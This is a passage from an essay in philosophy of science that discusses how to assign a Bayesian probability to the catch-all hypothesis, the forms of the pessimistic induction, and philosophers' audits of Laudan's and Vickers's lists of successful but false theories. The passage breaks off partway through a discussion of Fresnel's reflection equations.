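# Using the history of replaced theories to estimate the probability that the right theory has not been proposed

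## The catch-all hypothesis and the search for its probability

The catch-all hypothesis says that every theory so far proposed on a question is false. It matters in Bayesian philosophy of science, which expresses a scientist's confidence in a theory as a probability and revises that probability by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. Probabilities over a complete list of possibilities must add up to one, so a scientist who divides all the probability among the known theories is in effect certain that one of them is true. The history of science makes that certainty hard to accept, so some probability has to go to the catch-all hypothesis. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since at least the early 1960s about how much, and many of them think the question has no good answer. One possible answer is to count how often scientists have abandoned accepted theories for new ones and use that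 frequency to set the probability of the catch-all hypothesis.

### Three theories and a missing fourth

Early in the seventeenth century an astronomer could choose among three systems of the world. Ptolemy had put the earth at rest in the centre. Copernicus had put the sun there. Tycho Brahe kept the earth at rest, with the sun circling it, but let the other planets circle the sun. Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, uses the case to illustrate Bayes' theorem, the rule by which a Bayesian revises probabilities. Call the theories T1, T2 and T3, and let E be a new observation. If the three theories exhaust the possibilities, the probability of T1 in the light of E is

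P(T1 | E) = P(E | T1) P(T1) / [P(E | T1) P(T1) + P(E | T2) P(T2) + P(E | T3) P(T3)]

Here P(T1) is the prior probability, the astronomer's confidence in T1 before the observation, and P(E | T1) is the likelihood, the probability of observing E if T1 is true. Suppose the astronomer starts by giving each system a probability of one third. Galileo's telescope then shows Venus passing through phases from a thin crescent to an almost full disc. Copernicus's and Tycho's systems both imply this and Ptolemy's excludes it, so the likelihoods are 1, 1 and 0. The probability of Ptolemy's system drops to zero, and the probabilities of the other two rise to one half each.

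The astronomer's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves them certain that one of the three systems is true. All three are false, because they build the planets' motions out of circles and the planets move in ellipses. The denominator includes only the ways of getting E under these three theories, so their probabilities will always add up to one unless the astronomer sees something that all three rule out. The solution is to add the term P(E | C) P(C) to the denominator, where C is the catch-all hypothesis and P(C) is the catch-all probability.

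Working scientists have made the same omission in modern times. Sturrock (1971), in *Science and the Weighing of Evidence*, points to a 1967 monograph on quasars that gives an "estimated probability of correctness" for each of six hypotheses but leaves out the possibility that all six are wrong.

The standard reference for the catch-all is the philosopher Abner Shimony's essay *Scientific inference* (1970). Shimony held that people may differ in their probabilities but must leave every seriously proposed hypothesis some real chance of success. According to Salmon, Shimony also took experience to show that science is difficult and frustrating, so the theories proposed so far deserve fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. However, Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, reports that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all any definite prior.

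### Barnard's question about ε

The term "catch-all" is older than Shimony's essay. It appears in *The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 1962), the transcript of a discussion among statisticians. Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if somebody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data, and nobody can. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, replied that one can always complete the list by adding a catch-all, "something else", whose probability may be poorly defined but is usually very small. Barnard was not persuaded, and asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else".

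Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, tried a different defence. He said that a posterior probability compares only the hypotheses people have suggested, and that a brilliant new one can be added when someone proposes it. A third statistician, Bartlett, objected that the new hypothesis's prior would then be zero one day and something else the next. Lindley replied that the prior might be ε instead of zero, and that the published probabilities are conditional on the hypotheses that share the remaining 1 − ε. Mathematicians usually write ε for an arbitrarily small quantity, but Barnard pointed out that this ε could be anything up to 1, and remarked that "choice of letter has an emotional significance." Lindley answered that he did not care what ε was as long as it was not 1.

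Lindley's position is coherent, but Barnard's follow-up example shows a problem with it. Suppose a statistician considers a different set of alternatives for each of two pennies, and gives each penny a probability of one third of being unbiased. If ε is 0.01 for the first penny and 0.9 for the second, the unconditional probabilities are 0.33 and about 0.03, and it would be foolish to bet on both pennies alike. Savage had made a related concession, that the "something else" device works provided you can tell yourself in good faith that something else is rather improbable. That is usually possible with pennies, but the dispute is about whether it is possible with theories of matter or heredity.

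One way to avoid estimating the catch-all's probability is to compare theories only with each other. Salmon observes that the ratio of two theories' posterior probabilities does not depend on the catch-all, because the denominators cancel. A scientist can then say that T1 is ten times as probable as T2 without any view about ε. This is enough for choosing which theory to work on, but not for deciding whether to believe T1, because T1 can be ten times as probable as T2 while both are almost certainly false.

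### A ceiling on the best theory

How much damage can a large catch-all probability do? The clearest answer comes from a debate over eliminative inference, the practice of ruling out theories until one remains and then believing it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that this practice is unsafe in fundamental science because of unconceived alternatives: theories that fit the present evidence about as well as the accepted one but that nobody has yet thought of. Ruhmkorff (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, puts the worry in Bayesian form. When evidence refutes a theory, the probability it held passes to the survivors in proportion to what they already have, and the catch-all is one of the survivors. So if no evidence tells against the catch-all, the best theory can never rise above

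P(best) / (P(best) + P(catch-all))

A scientist might assign a probability of 0.4 to the best theory, 0.1 to each of two rivals and 0.4 to the catch-all, and then refute the rivals one after the other.

| Stage | Best theory | Rival A | Rival B | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Rival A refuted | 0.44 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Both rivals refuted | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

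Eliminating every known competitor has raised the best theory's probability from 0.4 to 0.5. Without the catch-all, the same relative confidence in the known theories would have put the best theory at two thirds before the elimination and at 1 afterwards. The highest probability it can reach by elimination depends only on the ratio of the catch-all's probability to its own. The maximum is 0.8 if the catch-all is a quarter as probable as the best theory, and one third if it is twice as probable. If Stanford is right that there is probably at least one unconceived theory as plausible as our best, then the catch-all should be at least roughly as probable as the best theory, and elimination can raise the best theory's probability to about one half at most.

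All of this assumes that no evidence counts against the catch-all. Sturrock's scheme drops that assumption. Nobody can calculate what "none of these" predicts, so Sturrock has the theorist assign it the most noncommittal likelihoods possible. For a test with two possible outcomes and no other information, that means one half each. Each time the best theory correctly predicts the outcome of such a test with certainty, the ratio of the catch-all's probability to the best theory's is halved. If the best theory starts at 0.5, as in the bottom row of the table, five such predictions raise it to about 0.97. The catch-all's probability falls quickly, though Sturrock notes that it never reaches zero.

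This looks too easy, and Salmon explains why. The catch-all contains every theory not on the list, including ones that future scientists will discover. Some of these imply the present evidence just as firmly as the accepted theory does, so their likelihood is 1. Nobody can say what the average likelihood across the whole catch-all is without guessing the future history of science. Successful predictions do lower the catch-all's probability, but they do so by counting against the theories that predicted wrongly, and unconceived alternatives are by definition not among those. Ruhmkorff's ceiling therefore still applies, but it is set by the probability of the unconceived alternatives instead of the whole catch-all.

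Evidence can also raise the probability of the catch-all, when all the proposed theories do badly at explaining it. In 1831 the optician David Brewster complained that the wave theory of light could not account for the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases, but the particle theory he preferred could not account for them either. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong at that point.

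### When a new theory arrives

When someone eventually thinks of an alternative, a Bayesian has a technical problem, because Bayes' theorem revises the probability a theory already has, and the new theory had none of its own. The usual remedy, which the philosopher John Earman named "shaving off", is to take the new theory's probability out of the catch-all and leave the other theories' probabilities unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example in its notes on inductive logic, in which doctors discover a new disease and the hypothesis that it is causing a patient's symptoms becomes explicit. In the example above, a Bayesian might give a new theory 0.15 of the catch-all's 0.4, leaving 0.25 in the catch-all.

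Earman himself found two faults with shaving off, which Romanovskiy sets out. Each new theory takes its probability from the reserve, so later theories start with smaller and smaller probabilities, and eventually with almost none. Shaving off also leaves the probabilities of the old theories unchanged when a new one is proposed, whereas Einstein's special theory of relativity reduced credence in the competing theories of Lorentz and Abraham. A more drastic method is to reset all the probabilities from scratch. Ruhmkorff doubts that either method helps the believer in current theories much, if Stanford is right. Finding one unconceived alternative is no reason to think it was the last, and might even be a reason to make the reserve larger.

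In 2016 the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a version that avoids the faults of Earman's by not giving the catch-all a numerical probability. In Romanovskiy's presentation, the catch-all has an unspecified likelihood and an unspecified prior r between 0 and 1, and the priors of the known theories are multiplied by 1 − r. Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of testing positive in a kitchen that takes the legal precautions, and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. All five test positive. With equal priors, carelessness is 3.2 million times as probable as compliance, but even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about three times in ten thousand. So the inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test kit is contaminated, gives it a prior retroactively, and reapplies the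 old evidence. Contamination is then 3,125 times as probable as carelessness.

That seems a fair picture of how a sensible person reasons. But r never gets a value, so the inspector doesn't learn how probable contamination is, only how its probability compares with those of the other two hypotheses. Ruhmkorff would let scientists choose their own value for r. Evidence that we have run out of serious alternatives, if it ever comes, may come generations after the scientists who needed it, and in the meantime optimists and pessimists may both be rational. This advice is humane, but it leaves open which group is better calibrated.

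### Taking the number from the record

Critics of the catch-all argue that we have no basis for giving it a probability because we do not know what it contains. De Canson replies in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that one can know useful things about a proposition without knowing its content. For example, someone who receives a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature has good reason to expect something other than a novel or a volume of poems, even without knowing what it will be. Similarly, a physicist who has seen one fashionable theory after another fail has some reason to expect today's to fail too.

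De Canson's physicist knows which way to adjust the catch-all probability but not what figure to give it. Salmon suggests how to get one, by treating prior probabilities as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed. Applying his idea to the catch-all, one could collect past theories that resembled the present one when scientists accepted them, find the share later replaced by a theory nobody had conceived at the time, and use that share as the catch-all probability. If the share were seven in ten, the scientist would reserve 0.7 for the catch-all and leave 0.3 for all the theories already proposed. The method is attractive because it avoids the likelihood Salmon found intractable. The past theories had already passed their tests when scientists accepted them, so the frequency, if it applies at all, applies to the catch-all after the evidence has come in.

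A high catch-all probability would count against scientific realism, the view that our empirically successful theories are probably at least approximately true. Larry Laudan's well-known argument from discarded theories also targets realism. A theory is empirically successful in this sense if its known observable consequences agree with the data in sufficiently many cases. It is approximately true if it is close to the truth but not strictly true, though philosophers have no agreed definition of this closeness. The proposal still needs the notion, because few people want a count that treats theories like Copernicus's as plain failures. His system is strictly false, but it was right that the earth goes round the sun. If "false" means "not exactly true", the catch-all probability for most large theories is close to one, and no historical research is needed to establish that. The interesting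 number is the probability that none of our theories is even approximately true.

Two further terms come from statistics. The base rate is the proportion of true theories in the pool from which a theory comes, counting successful and unsuccessful theories alike. If only one theory in a thousand is true, even a stringent test may pass more false theories than true ones. The reference class is the set of past cases used to measure how often an outcome occurred and so estimate its probability in a new case. The choice of class can determine the estimate. Romanovskiy accepts that history supports a high catch-all probability for theories about what matter fundamentally is, but doubts that it supports any definite figure for a question such as whether syphilis was native to Europe or came from the Americas. Choosing a class is difficult even within a single subject. Stanford showed that nineteenth-century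 students of heredity repeatedly missed serious alternatives to their own theories, but Ruhmkorff asks how that can count against modern genetics, which is so different from anything they proposed.

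## The pessimistic induction and its forms

The pessimistic induction, or pessimistic meta-induction, is the argument that since many successful theories of the past proved false, many successful theories of today are probably false too. The name covers several arguments with different premises. Stated this way, it resembles an estimate of a frequency, which a Bayesian needs in order to give the catch-all hypothesis a probability, but some versions yield no frequency.

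### From Poincaré to Putnam

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the modern argument to a quarrel among Parisian intellectuals in the 1890s over what they called the bankruptcy of science. Tolstoy joined the quarrel with an 1893 essay, predicting that later generations would regard some nineteenth-century science much as his own regarded medieval scholasticism, unless the century was an exception, "which is a supposition we have no right to make". The mathematician Henri Poincaré replied to such pessimists at a physics congress in Paris in 1900 and reused the reply in a book two years later. In *The Theories of Modern Physics*, he describes a man of the world who sees theories abandoned one after another, "ruins piled upon ruins", and predicts that the theories now in fashion will soon fall too.

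Poincaré gave the best-known early statement of the pessimistic induction, but he thought its scepticism superficial. Physicists had given up Fresnel's picture of light as a motion in an ether, but his equations for reflected light remained part of Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. Poincaré concluded that the relations these equations expressed were real and permanent.

The physiologist Charles Richet had already drawn an optimistic induction from the same history. He collected cases in which scientists had solved problems that others had called unsolvable. In 1823, for example, two researchers wrote that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of the blood, and forty years later chemists had isolated it. Richet reached the opposite conclusion from the pessimists because he counted solved problems, while they counted discarded theories.

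Hilary Putnam gave the argument its modern form in 1978. He was concerned with reference, the relation between a term and the thing it names. "Electron" refers because electrons exist, while "phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off, does not. Putnam feared that if no term from the science of "more than fifty (or whatever) years ago" referred, then by a "meta-induction" no theoretical term in use today would turn out to refer either. He considered this a disaster for realism and adopted a theory of reference that would block this conclusion. Taken literally, his premise implies that the frequency of reference among old terms is zero. But the premise is false on Putnam's theory, because Dalton's "atom" and Mendel's "gene" refer even though both men were wrong about much else.

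In 1981 the philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith suggested that any theory will turn out to be false within "say 200 years" of its proposal. This estimates how long theories last rather than what proportion of them are false, and the word "say" indicates that the figure is rough.

### What Laudan argued

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan 1981), the paper that philosophers cite most often in this debate, appeared in the same year. Laudan was replying to Putnam and other realists who defended their view with the no-miracles argument, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. That argument requires us to infer from a theory's success both that its central terms refer and that it is approximately true.

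Laudan attacks both inferences with the same examples. He assumes that a theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were nothing like genes, no genetic theory would be close to the truth, however well confirmed. A successful theory about something that does not exist therefore counts against both inferences. His main case is the ether. Theories of an optical ether explained reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. Fresnel's version also implied that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a disc's shadow, and an experiment then revealed one. Laudan also lists twelve theories that he considers similar.

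Laudan also describes other kinds of failure. Until the 1960s most geologists denied that continents move sideways. Their theories were successful and about real things, but Laudan sees no sense in which they were nearly true. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents do move was also about real things, but it was unsuccessful for some thirty years. A theory can thus have either success or reference without the other, and Laudan concludes that a theory's success does not warrant the belief that all or most of its central terms refer to real things.

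This conclusion is more modest than the one philosophers often attribute to Laudan. He does not infer that present theories are false, or even probably false, and he ends by denying that he has refuted realism in principle. Norton (2026), in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, observes that Laudan never describes his argument as an induction over the history of science and never uses the word "pessimistic" in the paper. Norton still finds an unstated induction there, because Laudan collects cases in which success misled people and uses them against the general practice of inferring truth from success. Wray (2018), in *Four Pessimistic Inductions*, calls Putnam's argument a straight induction and notes that realist critics have recast Laudan's as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes an assumption by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it.

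### Refutation by counterexample

The version closest to Laudan's text runs as follows.

1. If success is a reliable sign of truth, successful theories are approximately true.
2. The ether theories, and others like them, were successful.
3. They were not approximately true.
4. Therefore success is not a reliable sign of truth.

Stathis Psillos, a realist, stated this argument as a *reductio*. The pessimist assumes, for the sake of argument, that today's successful theories are approximately true. Many of their predecessors were then not approximately true, because they described entities and mechanisms that today's theories reject. Those predecessors were also successful, so success cannot be our reason for believing that today's theories are approximately true. The advantage of this form is that the pessimist does not have to believe current science to call older theories false.

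The number of counterexamples the pessimistic induction needs depends on what realists claim. If they claim that every successful theory is approximately true, one is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the argument then does not need history, because a single false but successful theory from the present would serve just as well. Few realists claim anything so strong. Mizrahi, in *The pessimistic induction*, takes their thesis to be that success is a reliable mark of approximate truth. A reliable mark can have exceptions, just as flying is characteristic of birds even though kiwis cannot fly. To argue against this weaker thesis, one has to know how common the exceptions are.

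A list of counterexamples cannot provide a rate of failure, however long it is. Suppose that all twelve theories on Laudan's list were successful and false. If there have been fifteen successful theories in the history of science, at least 80 per cent of them were false, but if there have been 1,200, the twelve make up only 1 per cent. The argument doesn't require anyone to count the successful theories that have held up, so the list gives a numerator without a denominator. It shows only that the rate of failure is greater than zero. A Bayesian who has already set aside some probability for the catch-all learns nothing from the list about how much to set aside.

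### From past theories to all theories

A second version is an ordinary generalisation from a sample.

1. Some percentage, X, of the successful past theories that we have examined are false.
2. These theories are a fair sample of all successful theories.
3. Therefore about X per cent of all successful theories are false.

This induction estimates the share of false theories among past and present theories together, and in more ambitious versions among future ones too. That share may be a poor guide to any one period. Suppose that 90 of 100 past theories are false, and 30 of 100 present ones. A fair sample of all 200 would put the share at about 60 per cent, which is too low for the past theories and twice the true share for the present ones.

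One variant estimates the minimum share of false theories without relying on current science to identify them. Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* discusses this argument from inconsistency. If scientists have accepted several theories of the same phenomenon in succession, and each contradicts all the others, then at most one is true. At least two thirds of the theories are therefore false if there are three, and at least six sevenths if there are seven.

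The logic is sound, and I think this is the cleanest number any version offers. But it is the minimum share of false theories among all those accepted so far, including the current one, which may be the exception. To infer the probability that the current theory is false, the pessimist must treat that theory as a random draw from the sequence, as Ruhmkorff points out. The calculation also works only for strict truth, because theories that contradict each other, such as Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, may both be approximately true.

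### From past theories to present ones

The third version drops the population of all theories and goes straight from the past to the present.

1. A fraction *f* of successful past theories are false.
2. Successful present theories are no less likely to be false than successful past ones were.
3. Therefore the probability that a given successful present theory is false is at least about *f*.

This is the right kind of number because it is a probability for a theory that somebody holds now. The second premise, which is Tolstoy's, is that his own century should not be treated as an exception. In 1976 the philosopher Mary Hesse gave the name "principle of no privilege" to a similar assumption, that our theories are as subject to radical change as earlier theories proved to be. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that pessimists have to show two things before the projection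 can affect anyone's beliefs: that our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own, and that people who come to think themselves unreliable ought to lower their confidence in their theories. Roush defends the second claim but holds that pessimists have not made their overall case.

Ruhmkorff raises a different difficulty, which is that theories of the same phenomenon are not independent of each other. Suppose Hercule Poirot finds convincing alibis for his first five suspects. He knows that somebody committed the murder, so each alibi makes the remaining suspects more likely to be guilty, whereas a simple projection from the alibis would suggest that nobody did it. Theories exclude one another in much the same way, and each refutation leaves fewer candidates for the truth.

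This helps the current theory a good deal if there are ten plausible candidates, and hardly at all if there are half a million. Ruhmkorff thinks pessimists must show that there are enough candidates, though one or two unconceived ones as plausible as the current best would suffice. He also describes how the two sides treat the catch-all when a new and better theory arrives. The pessimist raises its probability because scientists have been wrong yet again, and the optimist lowers it because there is one fewer possibility left to find. According to Ruhmkorff, no Bayesian rule forces either response. The frequency *f* alone therefore cannot settle this disagreement.

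Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives comes closest to the catch-all hypothesis. It also projects from the past, but from past scientists to present ones, who Stanford thinks are no better at exhausting the possibilities. To quantify this version, one would estimate the share of past occasions on which there was an alternative that nobody had thought of. Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's cases show at most that individual scientists are bad at detecting alternatives when there are any. Even if scientists miss nine in ten of the alternatives that exist, we cannot infer from this how often alternatives exist. To estimate that, one would have to examine a sample of accepted theories that were not chosen because scientists had missed rivals to them.

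### "Many" and "most"

The standard statement of the pessimistic induction uses the ambiguous word "many" twice. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, write that we find "many or most" successful past theories to have been false, as if the choice between "many" and "most" mattered little, but it makes a large difference to an estimate.

On the weak reading, "many" means a considerable number. A long list of failed theories establishes this without a count of all theories, but many of today's theories could be false in this sense while any particular one was very probably true. On the strong reading, "many" means most, and the conclusion is that a present theory is more likely false than true. Supporting that conclusion requires counting the theories that survived as well as those that failed, and even then it only puts the probability of falsehood above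 one half.

The debate about realism mostly concerns the strong reading, since a realist can admit that one successful theory in five is false. A Bayesian should care about the cases in between, because reserving a probability of 0.2 for the catch-all is very different from reserving 0.01, even though a realist could accept either figure.

### Global and local versions

Ruhmkorff calls an induction global if its conclusion covers all the theories that scientists now accept. A local induction covers only a single field, or the theories that scientists accepted based on a particular method. All the versions above, and the rates estimated from them, can be global or local. A global rate averages over ancient astronomy and modern chemistry, and it would assign the same probability of error to the germ theory of disease as to a new proposal about dark matter. A local rate uses a narrower reference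 class, in which researchers can sometimes count the cases. Ruhmkorff's example is clinical medicine, where researchers have measured how often later studies contradict highly cited findings.

He also argues that the global version undermines itself, because it uses induction to conclude that the methods of science, including induction, are unreliable. A pessimist can instead claim only that scientific methods have produced inconsistent results over the centuries. But this is compatible with most past theories being false and most present ones true, so it gives no rate of false theories among present ones. A local induction can avoid undermining itself by using methods other than those it challenges.

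A local rate, however, applies only where it was measured. The medical figure concerns particular claims about treatments and their effects, so it gives no reason to doubt germ theory. Ruhmkorff thinks that collecting enough local rates can't produce a global one either, because whoever collects them has to trust the methods used to count.

### Six out of seven

Laudan's paper does contain one ratio. He guesses that, among the successful theories of the past, about six have turned out to be largely about things that do not exist for every one whose central terms still seem to refer. Magnus and Callender turn this into a frequency. If there are six failures for each survivor, six theories in every seven are failures, so

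P(false | successful) = 6/7 ≈ 0.86

If we also assume that a present theory is successful, the probability that it is true is 1/7, or about 0.14. Magnus and Callender say this would follow if Laudan could establish the ratio. They then point out that the figure describes only past theories, and they accuse the whole argument of neglecting base rates.

Laudan offers very little evidence for the ratio. He says that a proper test would require an extensive search of the historical record, which he could not carry out in the paper. He names many failures but never lists the successful theories whose terms do refer, so a reader cannot check the ratio. If he had guessed two failures per survivor, the failure frequency would have been 0.67, and if he had guessed ten, it would have been 0.91. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks where the ratio comes from and how to tell where one theory ends and the next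 begins.

Laudan's sentence describes the surviving theories as "highly successful" but the failures only as "once successful". The lower standard lets in more failures, so applying the higher standard to both groups might well give a smaller ratio. But Laudan's ratio is about reference and Magnus and Callender's formula is about truth, so the ratio for their formula may be larger. A theory can refer to real things and still be badly wrong, as the geologists' theories of fixed continents were, so if one successful theory in seven refers, at most one in seven is approximately true. Ruhmkorff therefore reads Laudan as putting the ratio of false to true theories at more than six to one.

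Even if carefully measured, 6/7 would be the share of successful theories that were false. The catch-all hypothesis is that every theory proposed so far is false, so 6/7 would not be its probability. In 1940 most geologists were wrong about the continents, but Wegener had already proposed that continents move. Geologists accepted his idea only after major changes, so it is debatable whether the right theory was available in 1940, but its central claim certainly was. A count of false accepted theories includes every such case. The share of cases in which all the proposed theories were false therefore cannot be higher than the share in which the accepted theory was false, and it may be much lower.

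## Auditing the lists of successful theories later judged false

The best-known evidence for the pessimistic induction is Laudan's list of twelve theories. He says each was once successful and well confirmed, although some of its central terms referred to nothing. Philosophers have argued about the entries ever since. A theory belongs on the list only if it was both successful and false, and neither word has a settled meaning, so anyone estimating a failure rate from history has to define both before counting.

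### Laudan's twelve examples

Laudan calls a theory successful if it worked in a variety of explanatory contexts, led to confirmed predictions and had a broad explanatory scope. He deliberately set a low standard. If realists demanded much more, he argued, most of science would probably count as unsuccessful and they would have no success left to explain.

Seven of his examples involve things that do not exist: the crystalline spheres thought to carry the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy, the effluvia that electrified bodies supposedly gave off, phlogiston, caloric (a fluid that chemists identified with heat), the vital forces of physiology, and two ethers, one for light and one for electromagnetism.

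The other five are false in more varied ways. Catastrophist geology relied on a worldwide flood that never happened, and spontaneous generation does not occur. The theory of circular inertia wrongly held that undisturbed bodies keep moving in circles. Humoral physicians blamed illness on an imbalance of bodily fluids, at least one of which, blood, exists. The vibratory theory of heat is an odd entry, since physicists still explain heat by the motion of particles. It fits Laudan's description only in versions in which an ether vibrates. So his test for falsity, that a theory's central terms refer to nothing, fits some of his examples much better than others.

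### Novel predictions and mature fields

Realists usually reply by raising the standard of success. In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos (1999) counts a theory as successful only if it has made novel predictions. Anyone can make a theory fit the known facts by building them into it, so such a fit is weak evidence that the theory is true. A prediction is novel if the phenomenon was unknown, or if it was known but not used in constructing the theory, as with Newton's prediction of the tides. Psillos gives more weight to predictions of unknown phenomena because they put the theory at greater risk of refutation. He doubts that the theories of crystalline spheres or circular inertia had any success by this standard.

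Psillos also requires the field to have been mature, meaning that its researchers shared well-entrenched beliefs that limited which theories they could take seriously. In his view, the study of heat became mature once physicists accepted Newtonian mechanics, the impossibility of perpetual motion and the principle that heat flows only from warmer bodies to colder ones. Humoral medicine and the effluvial theory of static electricity fail this test.

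That removes four of the twelve by name. Psillos admits that this does not refute the pessimist, because the caloric theory and the nineteenth-century optical ether theories pass both tests and most people still consider them false.

Laudan had anticipated the appeal to maturity. He pointed out that some realists defined a mature science as one whose new theories keep the old ones as special cases, which makes it true by definition that mature sciences preserve their theories. Psillos's definition avoids this circularity. But Laudan also objected that immature sciences had successes too, and that a realist who sets those sciences aside no longer explains why science in general succeeds.

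Requiring successful novel predictions shortens the list further. In 1985 the realist Alan Musgrave wrote that few of the theories on it, "arguably none", had made such a prediction. Vickers (2016), in *Towards a realistic success-to-truth inference for scientific realism*, replies that the difference between few and none matters, because one good case undermines the inference from novel success to approximate truth. He reports that philosophers have gradually accepted three such cases. Laplace used the caloric theory to predict the speed of sound in air. Joseph Priestley used phlogiston theory to predict that heating a calx, the powder left when a metal burns, in hydrogen would restore the metal. The optical ether theory implied the bright spot in the shadow of a disc.

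Two more of the twelve theories have a claim to success because of predictions described in Vickers's *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2013). The anatomist Meckel belonged to a school that believed a vital force directs the growth of embryos. In 1811 he predicted that human embryos would have gill slits, which researchers found in the late 1820s. In the 1890s Hendrik Lorentz used an ether theory of the electron to predict that an electron's mass varies with its velocity. The gill slits may not help the pessimist much, as Vickers explains in *Contemporary Scientific Realism and the 1811 Gill Slit Prediction*. A realist can argue that Meckel's prediction came from his empirical knowledge, not from the idea of a vital force. Also, by Bayes' theorem, a correct prediction greatly raises a theory's probability only if the result was very improbable beforehand.

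| Laudan's example | Verdict under the stricter standards |
|---|---|
| Crystalline spheres | Out: doubtful success |
| Humoral medicine | Out: immature field |
| Effluvial theory of static electricity | Out: immature field |
| Catastrophist geology | Out: no novel prediction on the later lists |
| Phlogiston | In: hydrogen turns a calx into metal |
| Caloric | In: speed of sound in air |
| Vibratory theory of heat | Out: no novel prediction on the later lists |
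| Vital forces | Disputable: gill slits in human embryos |
| Electromagnetic ether | Arguable: electron's mass varies with velocity |
| Optical ether | In: bright spot behind a disc |
| Circular inertia | Out: doubtful success |
| Spontaneous generation | Out: no novel prediction on the later lists |

### Vickers's twenty episodes

Vickers drew up the 2013 list to test realists by their own standard, successful novel prediction. In each of its twenty entries, a false theory or assumption led to such a prediction. Five of the entries appear in the table above. Others include Rankine's explanation of heat by tiny vortices, Kekulé's theory of the benzene molecule, Dirac's prediction of the positron and the steady-state theory of the universe.

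One of the simplest examples is a rule that Titius published in 1764. If the earth's distance from the sun is 10 units, the rule gives the planets' distances as 4 + 3 × 2ⁿ, where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. The distance for n = 3 falls in the gap where the asteroids lie. The next planet beyond Saturn should be at 4 + 3 × 64 = 196, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at about 192. The rule looks less impressive now because it puts Neptune nearly 30 per cent too far out.

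A correct prediction can also be too vague to be strong evidence for a theory. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), Immanuel Velikovsky used myths and ancient manuscripts to argue that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, which nearly collided with the earth a few thousand years ago. He concluded that Venus must still be hot. Most scientists expected a cold surface because the planet's clouds reflect so much sunlight, but Velikovsky was right. No realist could call his theory approximately true. Vickers argues that realists need not worry about this case because any temperature above about 50°C would have counted as "hot", and a prediction that vague could easily come true by luck.

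Realists therefore have to require predictions to be impressive as well as novel, and impressiveness comes in degrees. Vickers suggests that confidence in a theory should also come in degrees. Bayesians will welcome that, but it makes successful theories harder to count, because there is no natural line between those successful enough to include and the rest.

In another episode, the false belief may have only inspired the discovery. A simple telescope lens bends different colours by different amounts, leaving coloured fringes around the image. In the middle of the eighteenth century, Chester Moor Hall and John Dollond reasoned that the human eye avoids fringes by passing light through two different media, so a double lens made from two kinds of glass should avoid them too. Their lenses worked, but the eye does not in fact remove the fringes, and the brain corrects for them. Vickers answers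 on the realist's behalf that the working design came from facts about how glass bends light, and that the mistake about the eye only prompted the lens-makers to look for it.

Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction, from the 1880s, is harder to dismiss. It predicts the pattern that light makes after passing through an opening in a screen. Kirchhoff assumed that light within the opening behaves as if the screen were not there, and his predictions match experiments extremely well. Calculations from Maxwell's equations have since shown that the assumption is badly wrong. In 2011 Vickers and Juha Saatsi presented this as a case where a radically false assumption had produced an impressive success. Two years later Vickers withdrew the conclusion, without any new historical evidence. Kirchhoff's assumption specifies both the amplitude of the light at every point in the opening and how fast that amplitude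 changes, and the prediction may depend only on a part of this information that is nearly correct. Nobody has yet shown whether it does, so the case remains undecided.

### Lyons's additions

Lyons (2003), in *Explaining the Success of a Scientific Theory*, names thirteen theories that correctly predicted something previously unknown but cannot be true according to current science. Seven of them also feature in episodes on Vickers's list. The other six are Newtonian mechanics, Maxwell's ether theory, Dalton's atomic theory, Mendeleev's periodic law, Fermat's principle of least time and the original big bang theory. Vickers left these out as less significant for the debate. The omission of Newtonian mechanics is easy to understand, because most realists would call it approximately true even though it is strictly false.

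The list has kept growing. In *Scientific Realism* (2025), Lyons gives some twenty-five examples, from Thales's view that water is the source of everything to Einstein's static universe. He uses them first against the claim that theories with novel success are true, so a successful theory need only be strictly false to be listed. Lyons (2015), in a handbook article also called *Scientific Realism*, points out that at least one of our two most successful current physical theories meets that standard, because general relativity and quantum field theory contradict each other.

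The lists also count different things. Lyons lists phlogiston theory twice, once in general and once in the chemist Carl Scheele's version. Vickers has separate entries for Bohr's prediction and Sommerfeld's, which came from successive versions of the same model of the atom. Counting models instead of predictions would give a lower total.

### Fresnel's theory without the ether

Fresnel's theory of light is on all these lists, but people who agree about its history can still disagree about whether it was false. Fresnel held that light is a vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that fills space. To find the brightness at a point, he treated every point on an advancing wave as the source of a small new wave and added up the small waves that arrive. Waves from around the edge of an opaque disc travel the same distance to the centre of its shadow, so they arrive in step and reinforce one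 another, and there should be a bright spot there. Poisson derived this prediction as an objection to the theory, but Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

Fresnel also worked out the equations for reflected light that Poincaré later cited against the pessimists. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface of a piece of glass, the ratio of the reflected amplitude to the incoming amplitude is

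r = −sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

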